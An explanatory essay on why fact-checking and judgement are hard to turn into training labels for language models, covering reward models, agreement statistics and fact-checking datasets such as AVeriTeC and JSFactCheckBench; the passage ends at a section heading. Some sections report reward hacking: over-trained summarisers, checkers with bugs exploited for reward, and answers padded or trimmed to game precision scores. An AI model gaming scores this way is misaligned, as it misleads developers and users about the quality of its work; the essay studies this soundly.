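# Why fact-checking and judgement are hard to turn into training data for language models

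## What a label is, and what fact-checking and judgement involve

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of existing writing, which makes it fluent and gives it information but does not make it answer questions well or truthfully. To improve its answers, they train it again on labelled examples. A label records the right answer for an example, or the better of several answers. The person or model that assigns it is called the labeller. Labellers often disagree about the same example, so the makers of a dataset choose a final label by a vote, a discussion or an expert's ruling. This is called the gold label, and the dataset treats it as correct.

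Good labels are easy to get when a machine can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. They are much harder to get for fact-checking (finding out whether a claim is true) and judgement (choosing well among options that sensible people could defend). Some of the difficulty comes from the work itself, and some from how training uses the labels.

### Three ways a label trains a model

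The simplest method is imitation. Labellers write good answers, and developers adjust the model to make similar answers more probable. This is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to build InstructGPT from OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors and began by fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts with labeller-written answers, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The label here is a complete answer, and training treats all of it as equally worth copying. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the procedure doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym.

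People can often recognise a better answer more easily than they can write one, and preference data exploits this. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a labeller marks which one they like better. Developers use these records to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single number as its score. The link between scores and choices is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

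P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. A lead of 1 gives A a probability of about 0.73, and a lead of 3 about 0.95. Training starts from the labellers' choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. The scores change a lot when the reward model confidently ranks a pair the wrong way round, and hardly at all when it already ranks the pair correctly. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

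A single comparison carries very little information. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a pairwise label may hide how strong the preference was. A labeller who barely preferred one answer records the same label as a labeller who found the other answer appalling.

Once developers have a reward model, they can begin reinforcement learning. The language model produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the language model slightly to score higher next time. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned model they started with, because the reward model has seen few answers very different from that model's. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to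 have captured "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers.

A verifiable reward replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. The model being trained receives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly published models, introduced the name for this method. In mathematics, the function compares the final answer with a known one. For code, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a more recent open model, describes running the program against a set of test cases. People still wrote the answer key and the tests, but the scoring itself doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

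Developers commonly use all three methods in turn. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 both went through fine-tuning, then preference training (learning directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model), then verifiable rewards. For 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, no labeller compared the answers. Instead, a rule marked a larger model's answer as better than a much smaller model's. This rule is inexpensive to apply and probably right most of the time.

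In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, Verma (2026) sums up the three methods as teaching form, taste and judgment. Verma uses "judgment" to mean satisfying a program's check, which is close to the opposite of its ordinary sense, since the word usually covers cases where no such program exists.

### What a fact-check consists of

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2022) uses the example of a remark by Donald Trump about manufacturing: "I brought back 700,000 jobs. Obama and Biden brought back nothing." PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rated it false. Before giving that verdict, fact-checkers had to choose this claim out of everything politicians had said that week. They had to decide what it meant, including which months count towards which president and whether "brought back" refers to jobs created or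 to the net change. They then had to find employment figures and, where sources differed, decide which to trust. The whole process can take a professional several hours or several days.

A dataset built from such work usually keeps only the claim and the word "false". Guo and colleagues found that most datasets left out journalists' explanations for their verdicts. FEVER, a collection of about 185,000 claims that labellers made by altering sentences from Wikipedia, also records which sentences support or refute each claim. Even so, models trained on it relied largely on telltale words in the claims, which let them reach the right label without checking the evidence.

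The verdict is also a poor summary of what the checker found. "Half true" often means that a statement had two parts, one true and one false. "I have never lost a game of chess" is true but misleading if the speaker has never played. Trustworthy sources sometimes contradict each other, yet most of the research that Guo and colleagues reviewed relied on a single authority such as Wikipedia, so the task didn't include weighing sources. They therefore recommend the labels "supported" and "refuted" over "true" and "false" when a system has only compared a claim with evidence that nobody assessed.

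### What judgement is

Judgement means choosing well where criteria conflict, or where no agreed procedure settles the choice. Even summarising a Reddit post requires judgement, because a short summary leaves things out, a long one defeats its purpose, and the right balance depends on the reader. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), a plain-language account of the work by Stiennon and colleagues, reports that labellers tended to favour longer summaries, so the models drifted to the longest length allowed. People preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, and 65% after a correction for length. OpenAI had no procedure for deciding whether the labellers were wrong to favour length, and acknowledged that its method could train a model towards a given idea of good behaviour but could not determine what that idea should be.

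Fact-checking also involves a good deal of judgement, in choosing the claim, deciding what it means and weighing the sources. A verdict alone leaves out most of these steps.

### Measuring whether labellers agree

When nobody can look up the right answer, the usual evidence for a label is that another labeller would have given the same one. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of examples on which two labellers (or a labeller and the gold label) give the same answer. Suppose A and B each mark 100 claims as true or false:

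| | B: true | B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: true | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| A: false | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 20 = 80 claims, an agreement rate of 0.80. But both of them say "true" 70% of the time, so they would often agree even if neither had read a word. By chance alone both would say "true" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the claims and "false" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which makes 0.58 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

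kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers in computational linguistics have often taken 0.67 as the threshold for usable data, so 80% agreement falls short here. The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be much larger. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), describe a case in which 95% of the examples belong to one category. Two labellers would then agree on 90.5% of the examples by chance, so a pair who agree on 90% have done slightly worse than chance.

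Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of summary comparisons. The researchers, who had defined the task, agreed with each other on 73%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46 if chance agreement on a choice between two summaries is 50%.

Even high agreement among annotators doesn't prove that a label is correct. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

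### Five questions to put to any label

A label can let a developer down in ways that no agreement figure reveals. Five questions bring most of them to light:

1. Is there one right answer?
2. Can the labeller find it at a bearable cost?
3. Will it stay right?
4. Is it the right lesson for this particular model?
5. Does it still mean the same once developers train a model to raise its score?

Sometimes there is no single right answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI experiment, reports significant disagreement even among labellers who understood the task in a similar way and were trying to be consistent. The same person can also give different labels at different times. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments, gave each segment one of seven functions, and repeated the exercise between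 five weeks and ten months later. The expert's labels matched their earlier ones with a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29. Unfamiliarity with the categories cannot explain this, because the expert had invented them. The study covers only one reader and three texts, however, so the exact figures should not carry much weight.

Even when a right answer exists, finding it may take too much work. The roughly 65,000 comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' dataset took thousands of hours to collect, though each involved only a short post and two shorter summaries. At four hours per claim, fact-checking that many claims would take one person about 130 working years. Guo and colleagues also note that old fact-checks can go out of date and mislead, and a model trained on an outdated verdict will keep repeating it.

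A correct label can still teach a model the wrong lesson, and this problem is easier to miss than an incorrect label. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers asked labellers of summaries only to ensure accuracy. The labellers preferred sentences copied whole from the original, which were accurate, so the models learned to copy. The lesson also depends on what the model has already learned. A person may write a confident answer using facts the model hasn't learned, and a model trained to imitate such answers may make up facts when it is uncertain.

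Training can also weaken the link between a score and the quality people care about, because the score is only a measurable proxy for that quality. Stiennon and colleagues trained several models against the same reward model, optimising some harder than others. Light training improved the summaries, according to the labellers, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less. One of the over-trained summaries that OpenAI published begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Raising the training score without doing better at what the score should measure is called reward hacking. It can happen with scores for factual accuracy, and human approval can diverge from accuracy in much the same way.

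By contrast, a unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. In the benchmark SWE-bench, a model tries to fix real problems reported in software projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the tests that failed because of the problem must now pass, and the tests that passed before must still pass. The tests take little effort to run and give a yes-or-no answer, which stays the same as long as the surrounding code does. In training, the tests grade the model's own attempt, so the model never has to imitate someone who knew more.

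Unit tests are still imperfect labels. They can reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) audited the 27.6% of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them. Tests can also accept work that a professional would turn down, because whether a change is fit to merge is a matter of judgement that the tests do not cover. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would have refused roughly half of the test-passing changes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

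Training against a flawed test makes the flaws more harmful. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes experiments in which realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics and code let some wrong answers through, and simple optimisation methods found those answers and collected high rewards for them. The paper proposes trying many odd inputs on a checker before training starts and tightening it wherever it accepts a wrong answer. Developers can do this because they can run a test as often as they like, on any answer a model produces. A journalist's verdict covers only the claim the journalist checked, so it cannot be used to grade the new claims that a model makes in training.

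## Reusing journalists' verdicts: LIAR and AVeriTeC

Fact-checking organisations publish each verdict with the claim, the date and an article explaining the reasoning. Dataset builders can collect these verdicts instead of paying professionals for hours of work on every claim. The claims also come from real life, and a journalist has already judged them worth checking.

FEVER (2018), by contrast, consists of altered Wikipedia sentences. Its labels are supported, refuted and not enough information, and a typical false claim is "Telemundo is an English-language television network". Its telltale words arose because labellers often made true sentences false in the same few ways, such as by adding "not". False claims in FEVER are also unusually easy to refute, because the labeller started from a sentence that contradicts the claim. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) pointed out in *Missing Counter-Evidence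 Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that real rumours often have no such sentence.

William Yang Wang's LIAR (2017) uses professional verdicts instead. It contains about 12,800 short statements that PolitiFact rated on a six-point scale. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, list the ratings as true, mostly true, half true (partly accurate, with key omissions), mostly false (slightly truthful, without critical facts), false, and "pants on fire" (false and ridiculous). LIAR also lists the speaker and some background details, but no evidence. Unless a model has already learned the relevant facts, it can improve its accuracy on LIAR only by learning which speakers and phrases tend to receive which ratings.

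Some statements become impossible to check once they are separated from the article. *The Case for Assessing Claim Difficulty in Automatic Fact-Checking* (Singh, Das and colleagues, 2021) discusses a PolitiFact claim about "Midtown" in the "last quarter". A search for it mostly returns results about Manhattan. The claim was about Florida, but knowing the state still doesn't identify the city.

### How AVeriTeC retraces a fact-check

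Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, set out to keep the evidence and reasoning that LIAR leaves out. They began with 8,000 fact-checking articles and removed 1,339 that were duplicates, dead links or behind paywalls. Labellers from the data company Appen then worked through the rest:

1. One labeller reads the article, extracts its central claim and adds the context a stranger would need. "We have 21 million unemployed" needs a country, for instance. The labeller also records who made the claim and when. The researchers then drop predictions, opinions and claims that depend on images.
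2. A different labeller breaks the journalist's reasoning into questions and answers them from web pages, starting with the pages the article links to. If those are not enough, a search tool shows only pages published before the claim. The article itself doesn't count as evidence. This labeller also gives a provisional verdict, which may differ from the journalist's.
3. A third labeller, who has not seen the article, reads the claim with its questions and answers, chooses a verdict and writes a justification.
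4. If the two verdicts differ, new labellers repeat steps 2 and 3. If the verdicts still differ, the researchers discard the claim.

One example is the claim that Joe Biden's lead had disappeared in Nevada, Arizona, Georgia and Pennsylvania on 11 November 2020. The questions cover, state by state, which news organisations projected a Biden win. The answers list several for Nevada and Pennsylvania, two for Arizona and none for Georgia. The verdict is "refuted", on the grounds that many organisations expected him to win three of the four states. This reasoning is flawed because a projected win isn't the same as a lead in the count, but readers can see the flaw and object to it, which they couldn't do with the verdict alone.

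The process left 4,568 claims from 50 organisations: 3,068 for training, 500 for development and 1,000 for testing. About a quarter of them had needed a second round. Labelling cost roughly €9 for each claim kept. The four verdicts are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The last includes true statements that mislead by leaving out context. Journalists mostly check claims that look false, so 62% of the test claims are refuted and 25.5% are supported, even though the researchers included every claim marked true that they could find for the period.

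To measure agreement, a second group of labellers redid the questions, answers and verdicts for 100 finished claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report a kappa of 0.619, using a version that sets chance agreement at one in four because there are four labels. This implies that the groups agreed on about 71% of the claims:

agreement rate = 0.25 + 0.619 × (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.71

Fleiss' kappa, a more common version, estimates chance agreement from how often labellers use each label. Most claims are refuted, so this estimate is higher and kappa falls to 0.503. Both figures are below the usual threshold of 0.67, even though the sample contained only claims on which two labellers had already agreed.

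The labellers agreed even less about evidence. To check a claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa, one person might look up the country's rank in Africa and another its average consumption in litres. Both approaches are sensible, but AVeriTeC's automatic scoring compares the wording of a model's questions and answers with the labeller's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives no credit for a verdict if the evidence scores below 0.25. The two groups of human labellers scored 0.22 against each other.

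Models reproduce the verdicts fairly well without the evidence requirement. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists the accuracy of several systems on the 500 development claims. The best reached 75.2%, while GPT-4o without any evidence reached 53.2%. A program that always answered "refuted" would score 61%. The systems ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well score higher, but it's unclear how much a higher score would mean, because the best system already matches the gold labels about as often as the labellers matched one another.

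### How far professional fact-checkers agree

AVeriTeC's labellers were not trained journalists, so professional fact-checkers might agree with each other more. Their level of agreement on which claims to check is very different from their level of agreement on the verdict when two organisations check the same claim.

Fact-checkers seldom choose the same claims. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that both had checked only one statement in ten. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared more than 22,000 articles from PolitiFact and Snopes and found a match for about 6.5%. But overlap can be much higher when a newsroom aims for full coverage. Markowitz and colleagues found that when the Washington Post tried to catalogue all of President Trump's false statements, it covered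 77.4% of his statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse.

These choices affect what a model learns from a dataset. Lee and colleagues found that Snopes rated 28.65% of its claims true or mostly true, compared with 10.95% at PolitiFact. Training data from PolitiFact alone would therefore contain a much smaller share of true claims than data from Snopes, even if both organisations rated the same statement the same way.

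Lim found that fact-checkers rating the same claims agreed well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less in the middle of the scale. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) quotes a kappa of 0.52 from a draft of the study. The Washington Stand, a conservative commentary site, gives 0.47 for the published version, based on 77 claims.

Lee and colleagues had 749 shared claims to work with. PolitiFact and Snopes gave identical ratings to 69.6% of them. The researchers then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed:

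| Reason for the difference | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more categories | 98 | Snopes can also rate a claim "satire" or "miscaptioned" |
| Different focus | 59 | A 21% pay rise for Congress: false at Snopes, mostly false at PolitiFact because office budgets had risen |
| Not quite the same claim | 57 | "Five people died" and "only one person died" in the Capitol riot |
| Different timing | 13 | A rumour about the rapper DMX: unproven at Snopes, false at PolitiFact three days later |
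| Real contradiction | 1 | Whether Ben Carson's word "anyone" meant only immigrants |

One contradiction in 749 is impressive for the profession, but the ratings still aren't interchangeable as training labels. Models will learn different answers if one dataset records "false" for the pay rise and another records "mostly false", however good the explanation. When the researchers combined false with mostly false, and true with mostly true, agreement rose only to 74.2%.

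Agreement also seems lower when fact-checkers cannot choose their own material. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers research the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's algorithms had flagged. The Washington Stand reports that all three gave the same rating to only 49.3% of them. Rating a whole article is harder than rating one sentence, which probably explains part of the drop.

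### Evidence from the future, and evidence out of reach

A correct verdict is a poor training example if a model could not have reached it from the evidence provided. Glockner and colleagues examined ten datasets of real-world false claims and found that none provided evidence that was both sufficient to justify the verdict and available before anyone had checked the claim.

Much of their analysis concerns MultiFC, which combines verdicts from 26 fact-checking organisations with the results of Google searches. Some of the results are too recent for the claims they accompany. In a sample of 100 claims labelled false, five had been false when they were made but came with supporting evidence because later events had made them true.

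The search had often found the fact-check itself, an article by another organisation, or a copy. For a rumour about the singer Merle Haggard's will, one result was a Pinterest page beginning "Fake news reports that". Glockner and colleagues searched for such phrases and for the addresses of fact-checking sites, and flagged 69.7% of MultiFC's 16,244 false claims as having leaked evidence. They then read 100 of the unflagged claims and found leaked evidence for about a third. They also fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the search results alone. Its accuracy was 59% on claims with leaked evidence and 23% on the others. Giving it the claim as well hardly changed the first figure and raised the second only to 26%, so the model had mainly learned to find and repeat a journalist's verdict.

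AVeriTeC's date limit removes most of this leakage. But when labellers couldn't find a claim's date, they used the date of the fact-check, which may be several days later. Google also sometimes misdates pages. About 6% of answers in the development set still come from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

Date limits cannot help when the refuting evidence never existed as a document. One rumour held that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. No reliable source had said otherwise, because nobody had had a reason to. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to people who had wrongly assumed that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil harvested from sharks. A page about vaccine ingredients refutes the rumour only for someone who knows about that assumption. Glockner and colleagues studied how PolitiFact and Snopes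 had refuted 75 false claims. In 49 cases the refutation depended on knowing the claimant's source or reasoning, and the fact-checkers found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20. AVeriTeC records who made each claim, so a model can at least look for what that person was relying on.

Other evidence exists but is hard to get. Singh and colleagues searched Bing for claims that PolitiFact had checked and found that, on average, fewer than 10% of the websites PolitiFact had cited appeared in the top 50 results. About 40% of a sample of PolitiFact's sources were hard for software to read, for reasons such as paywalls, tables and video. Models have become much better at searching and reading tables since 2021, but they still cannot look up a journalist's conversation with a historian.

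### Ambiguous claims and faulty labels

A claim can remain ambiguous even when it is paired with good evidence. Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024) built the *AmbiFC* dataset to study this. They turned yes-or-no questions from search engine users into 10,722 claims and paired these with Wikipedia passages. At least five labellers read each passage that seemed to contain evidence and marked it as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. The same claim can have different labels with different passages, which makes the label harder to guess from the claim alone.

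One claim is "Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK". According to the passage, the coins match British ones in size and weight and occasionally turn up in circulation. One labeller chose "supporting", four chose "neutral" and two chose "refuting". They probably disagreed about whether "can be used" means that a shopkeeper might accept the coins or that the law allows it. A majority vote would record "neutral" and discard the other three labels, which were also reasonable.

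The remedy is to train on the whole spread of labels. The target for the coin claim becomes 1/7 supporting, 4/7 neutral and 2/7 refuting, and training reduces this quantity:

loss = −Σ h × log(m)

Here h is the share of labellers who chose a label, m is the probability the model gives it, and the sum runs over the three labels. The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the labellers' shares. The researchers measured the overlap between the two, where 1 is a perfect match. A model certain of "neutral" would score 4/7, or about 0.57, on the coin claim. Across the test data, a model trained on single labels averaged 0.77 and a model trained on the labellers' shares averaged 0.83.

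This is a real gain, but the spread of labels contains mistakes as well as legitimate readings. Agreement also fell when a claim contained a negation, and the researchers suspect that labellers confused supporting with refuting. A model trained on these labels would learn to reproduce that confusion.

Plain errors are common in other datasets. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, audited 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks for judging whether a document supports a statement. FEVER, LIAR and AVeriTeC were not among them. Four language models labelled every example, and model judges examined their reasoning wherever a model disagreed with the gold label. This left 344 examples for the researchers to read. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers never saw wrong labels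 that all four models accepted.

The errors changed which model looked better. MiniCheck, a small model fine-tuned for this task, ranked second of nine on the original labels but fell to fifth after the researchers corrected the errors and removed the ambiguous examples. OpenAI's much larger o1 rose from third to second.

### The supply of new verdicts

Published verdicts become less useful for testing models over time. Schlichtkrull and colleagues put their latest claims in the test set, so that a model trained only on earlier text could not have learned the answers. Those claims end in December 2021, and current models are trained on much later text, which may well include the fact-checks themselves. A fair test therefore needs recent verdicts.

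Fewer organisations now produce fact-checking verdicts. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten opened in 2025 and more than thirty stopped. The Washington Post abandoned its Fact Checker column after its longtime author, Glenn Kessler, left in July 2025. Funding is a large part of the problem. Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in early 2025. Nearly 160 projects worldwide were taking part in Meta's programme at the time, and participants in one survey had received about 45% of their 2024 revenue from the company.

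The verdicts that remain may also become harder to collect. Many publishers mark their articles with ClaimReview, a set of tags that lets software read the claim, the speaker and the rating. AVeriTeC collected its 8,000 articles through a Google tool that relies on these tags. Ryan counted about 38,000 tagged articles in the first five months of 2025, compared with 40,500 in the same months of 2024. In 2025 Google began removing the fact-check summaries that the tags had produced in its ordinary search results, which gives publishers less reason to add the tags.

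In September 2026 Meta was testing Community Notes, which users write and rate, in 16 Latin American countries. The company had suggested that its work with traditional fact-checkers could end, according to Bell's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026). The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported that Meta's Oversight Board had urged the company to keep professional fact-checking alongside the notes.

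## Checking a model's answers claim by claim: JSFactCheckBench

Journalists check what politicians say and what spreads online, but nobody publishes verdicts on the answers a language model writes, so a developer who wants to know which parts are true has to check them. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) checked 170 answers in Japanese for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. Their benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, tests how well models check facts. It also gives a good idea of what such verdicts would cost as training data, because the researchers recorded the hours, the prices and the evidence behind each one.

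### From 85 questions to 1,913 claims

The questions, such as whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, concern misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. For each of the 85 questions, the researchers took answers from two models, chosen at random from a pool of eleven. Another model split the answers into claims that a labeller could check separately, about 11.3 per answer.

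A search then collected up to ten web pages for each claim, all from an allowlist, a list of permitted sources fixed in advance, of 1,397 domains. The list relies on vetting by other institutions. It includes Japanese domains reserved for registered organisations, the sites of newspaper publishers' association members and companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly on subjects such as politics and disasters. The researchers left out two fact-checking sites because their articles might reveal the verdict.

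An allowlist is useful because critics can read it and object to it. But it is crude, because it treats every page on a domain alike, even though a company's own website can settle a claim about its product. The researchers also excluded PDF files because long ones would have taken the labellers too much time.

Every label has a reference time, the date for which the claim is judged, which is normally the day the researchers collected the evidence. (AVeriTeC's date limit instead excludes evidence published after the claim.) Answers to 46% of the questions can change, and some can change within days. "Does Apple Vision Pro have an F1 app?" is one of them. A correct label can become outdated, but because the labels are dated, a developer can find the old ones and check them again. If the developer fine-tunes a model on the claims without their dates, though, the model has no way to learn that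 an answer was temporary.

Three professional labellers judged each claim separately. They also marked how much it mattered to the question. "Calling an ambulance is generally free of charge" answers the question, while a remark about hospital fees is a side claim and the colour of Japanese fire engines is irrelevant. The gold labels came out as follows:

| | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Neither true nor false | Total |
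|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 250 | 70 | 140 | 23 | 483 |
| Side claim | 625 | 172 | 345 | 108 | 1,250 |
| Irrelevant | 54 | 8 | 74 | 44 | 180 |
| All claims | 929 (48.6%) | 250 (13.1%) | 559 (29.2%) | 175 (9.1%) | 1,913 |

About one in five of the claims that received a verdict was wrong. The 559 undecided claims are harder for a developer to handle. All but two claims in the benchmark had at least one page to read, so the labellers nearly always had material and still couldn't decide. But they had at most ten pages per claim, with no PDFs and nothing behind a paywall. Training a model to avoid all undecided claims would therefore also train it to avoid claims that are true but poorly documented.

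Only a quarter of the claims answer the question, so accuracy averaged over all claims is misleading. Niwa and colleagues tested six models as checkers, and each was less accurate on the claims that answered the question than on side claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for three models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best overall accuracy, 74.6%, but on the claims that answered the question it scored 67.0%, below GPT-5.1's 70.7%. The mix of labels is nearly the same for both kinds of claim, so it can't explain the gap. A likelier reason is that the questions come from rumours, and the claim that answers the question is the one people have been spreading falsehoods about.

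### Finding the evidence and reading it

To validate the labels, two more people relabelled 50 of the claims. Both of their labels matched the gold label on 94% of them, which is far better than the agreement on AVeriTeC's verdicts. But they were given the passage that the original labeller had relied on, so the 94% measures how well people agree about what a given passage shows. It is almost no evidence of whether they would have found the same passage, or any passage, themselves. With only 50 claims, the true figure could also plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%.

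The tests on models suggest that finding the right passage is a large part of the difficulty. Niwa and colleagues scored the models from 0 to 1, giving the three labels equal weight so that the rarer "refuted" counted as much as "supported". The models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when they received only the claim and the deciding passage, and between 0.46 and 0.71 when they received excerpts from all the candidate pages, including the deciding passage. The weaker models lost the most. GPT-5.1 fell from 0.77 to 0.70, nearly all of it from having to read a long extract from one page instead of a short passage. Having to choose among pages as well barely lowered its score. Real search is harder, because the results may not include the deciding passage.

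Human experts have the same trouble. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long, model-written research reports on their own subjects. The researchers mixed in claims whose correct labels they already knew, and had planted errors in four out of five of these. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. Then, when a model's label differed from the existing one, the model presented its evidence and the specialists decided which label had the better case. After four rounds, accuracy had risen to 90.9%. Some of the gain may come from checking the claims again, but the specialists were much better at weighing evidence found for them than at checking claims on their own.

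A single fact with a well-known source is much easier to check than a claim that depends on several scientific papers. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), three labellers with free use of the internet judged individual facts and reached a kappa of 0.77.

### When one labeller outvotes two

Because labellers often miss evidence, Niwa and colleagues used majority vote only when "supported" and "refuted" conflicted. If one labeller chose "supported" or "refuted" and the other two chose "not enough information", the researchers kept the one labeller's verdict. That labeller had a passage to support the verdict, and the others' failure to find it was not evidence against the verdict.

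Suppose, for illustration, that a deciding passage exists and each of the three labellers has a 60% chance of finding it. At least one will find it in 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% of cases, but a majority will find it in only 65%. If instead no page settles the claim, and each labeller has a 5% chance of reading too much into one, the rule produces an unjustified verdict in 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% of cases, compared with less than 1% under majority vote. So the rule works well if labellers overlook evidence much more often than they read too much into it.

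The 94% agreement is somewhat reassuring here, since people who saw the chosen passages mostly drew the same conclusion from them. A developer could also send every verdict made by only one labeller, with its passage, to a second. This would take little extra work because the search is already done.

The reasoning fails for claims that something has *not* happened. If an answer says, for instance, that the Japan Meteorological Agency has not announced an April start to extreme heat, the guidelines tell labellers to choose "supported" when none of the pages mentions such an announcement. This is sensible for events that would make the news. But no passage supports the verdict directly, and the override rule, as Niwa and colleagues state it, has no exception for such cases.

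### The price of one answer

The labelling took 294 hours and cost about $14,600, or $7.50 per claim for all three labellers. AVeriTeC's labelling cost a similar €9 per claim, although its labellers had a journalist's article to work from. At 11.3 claims per answer, checking one answer costs about $85 and takes about 1 hour 40 minutes of labellers' time.

Training needs many answers. A Meta experiment described below used about 4,000 questions and had the model write four answers to each. Checking those 16,000 answers at $85 each would cost about $1.4 million and take 27,000 hours, or roughly 15 working years. But the answers in that experiment were longer than the $85 estimate assumes. Before training, the model made about 45 claims per answer on Meta's tests, which would raise the cost to around $5.5 million.

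A large AI company could pay that. The delay is a bigger problem, because reinforcement learning cannot continue until the scores arrive. The labels are also hard to reuse, since the next training run produces different claims. Using one labeller instead of three would cut the cost by two-thirds, but it would leave only one chance to find the evidence.

### FActScore and SAFE

Developers therefore use models to do the checking. The method goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who asked models for short biographies and split each one into "atomic facts", statements that contain one piece of information. The score is a simple proportion:

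FActScore = facts supported by the source / all facts in the answer

ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. Human checking cost $4 per biography, or about 12 cents per fact, a sixtieth of the cost per claim in JSFactCheckBench. This was partly because most biographies had one labeller instead of three, but mainly because the task required little searching. Everyone in the sample had a Wikipedia page, and labellers checked facts only against Wikipedia. When two labellers checked the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts.

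Min and colleagues then automated the process. A program finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and a language model checks whether they support each fact. The best versions came within two percentage points of the human score for each model they tested. But these scores are averages, so a checker that wrongly accepts ten facts and wrongly rejects ten others still gets the score exactly right. This is fine for ranking models, but in training the checker scores one answer at a time, so its mistakes matter even if they cancel out on average.

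In 2024, SAFE extended the idea beyond biographies by checking facts against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. It agreed with the majority of human labellers on 84.5% of facts, according to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*.

Both checkers measure precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, and a model can raise its precision by saying less. Min and colleagues acknowledged this, giving the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she became queen. SAFE's developers therefore combined precision with a measure of recall, which gives full credit only to an answer with at least K correct facts. In figures that *HalluLens* (2025) reproduces, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 on the combined measure with K set at 64, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0. A model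 can also raise its count of correct facts by padding an answer with obvious or repeated ones, as *Core* (2024) warned.

### Training a model against a checker

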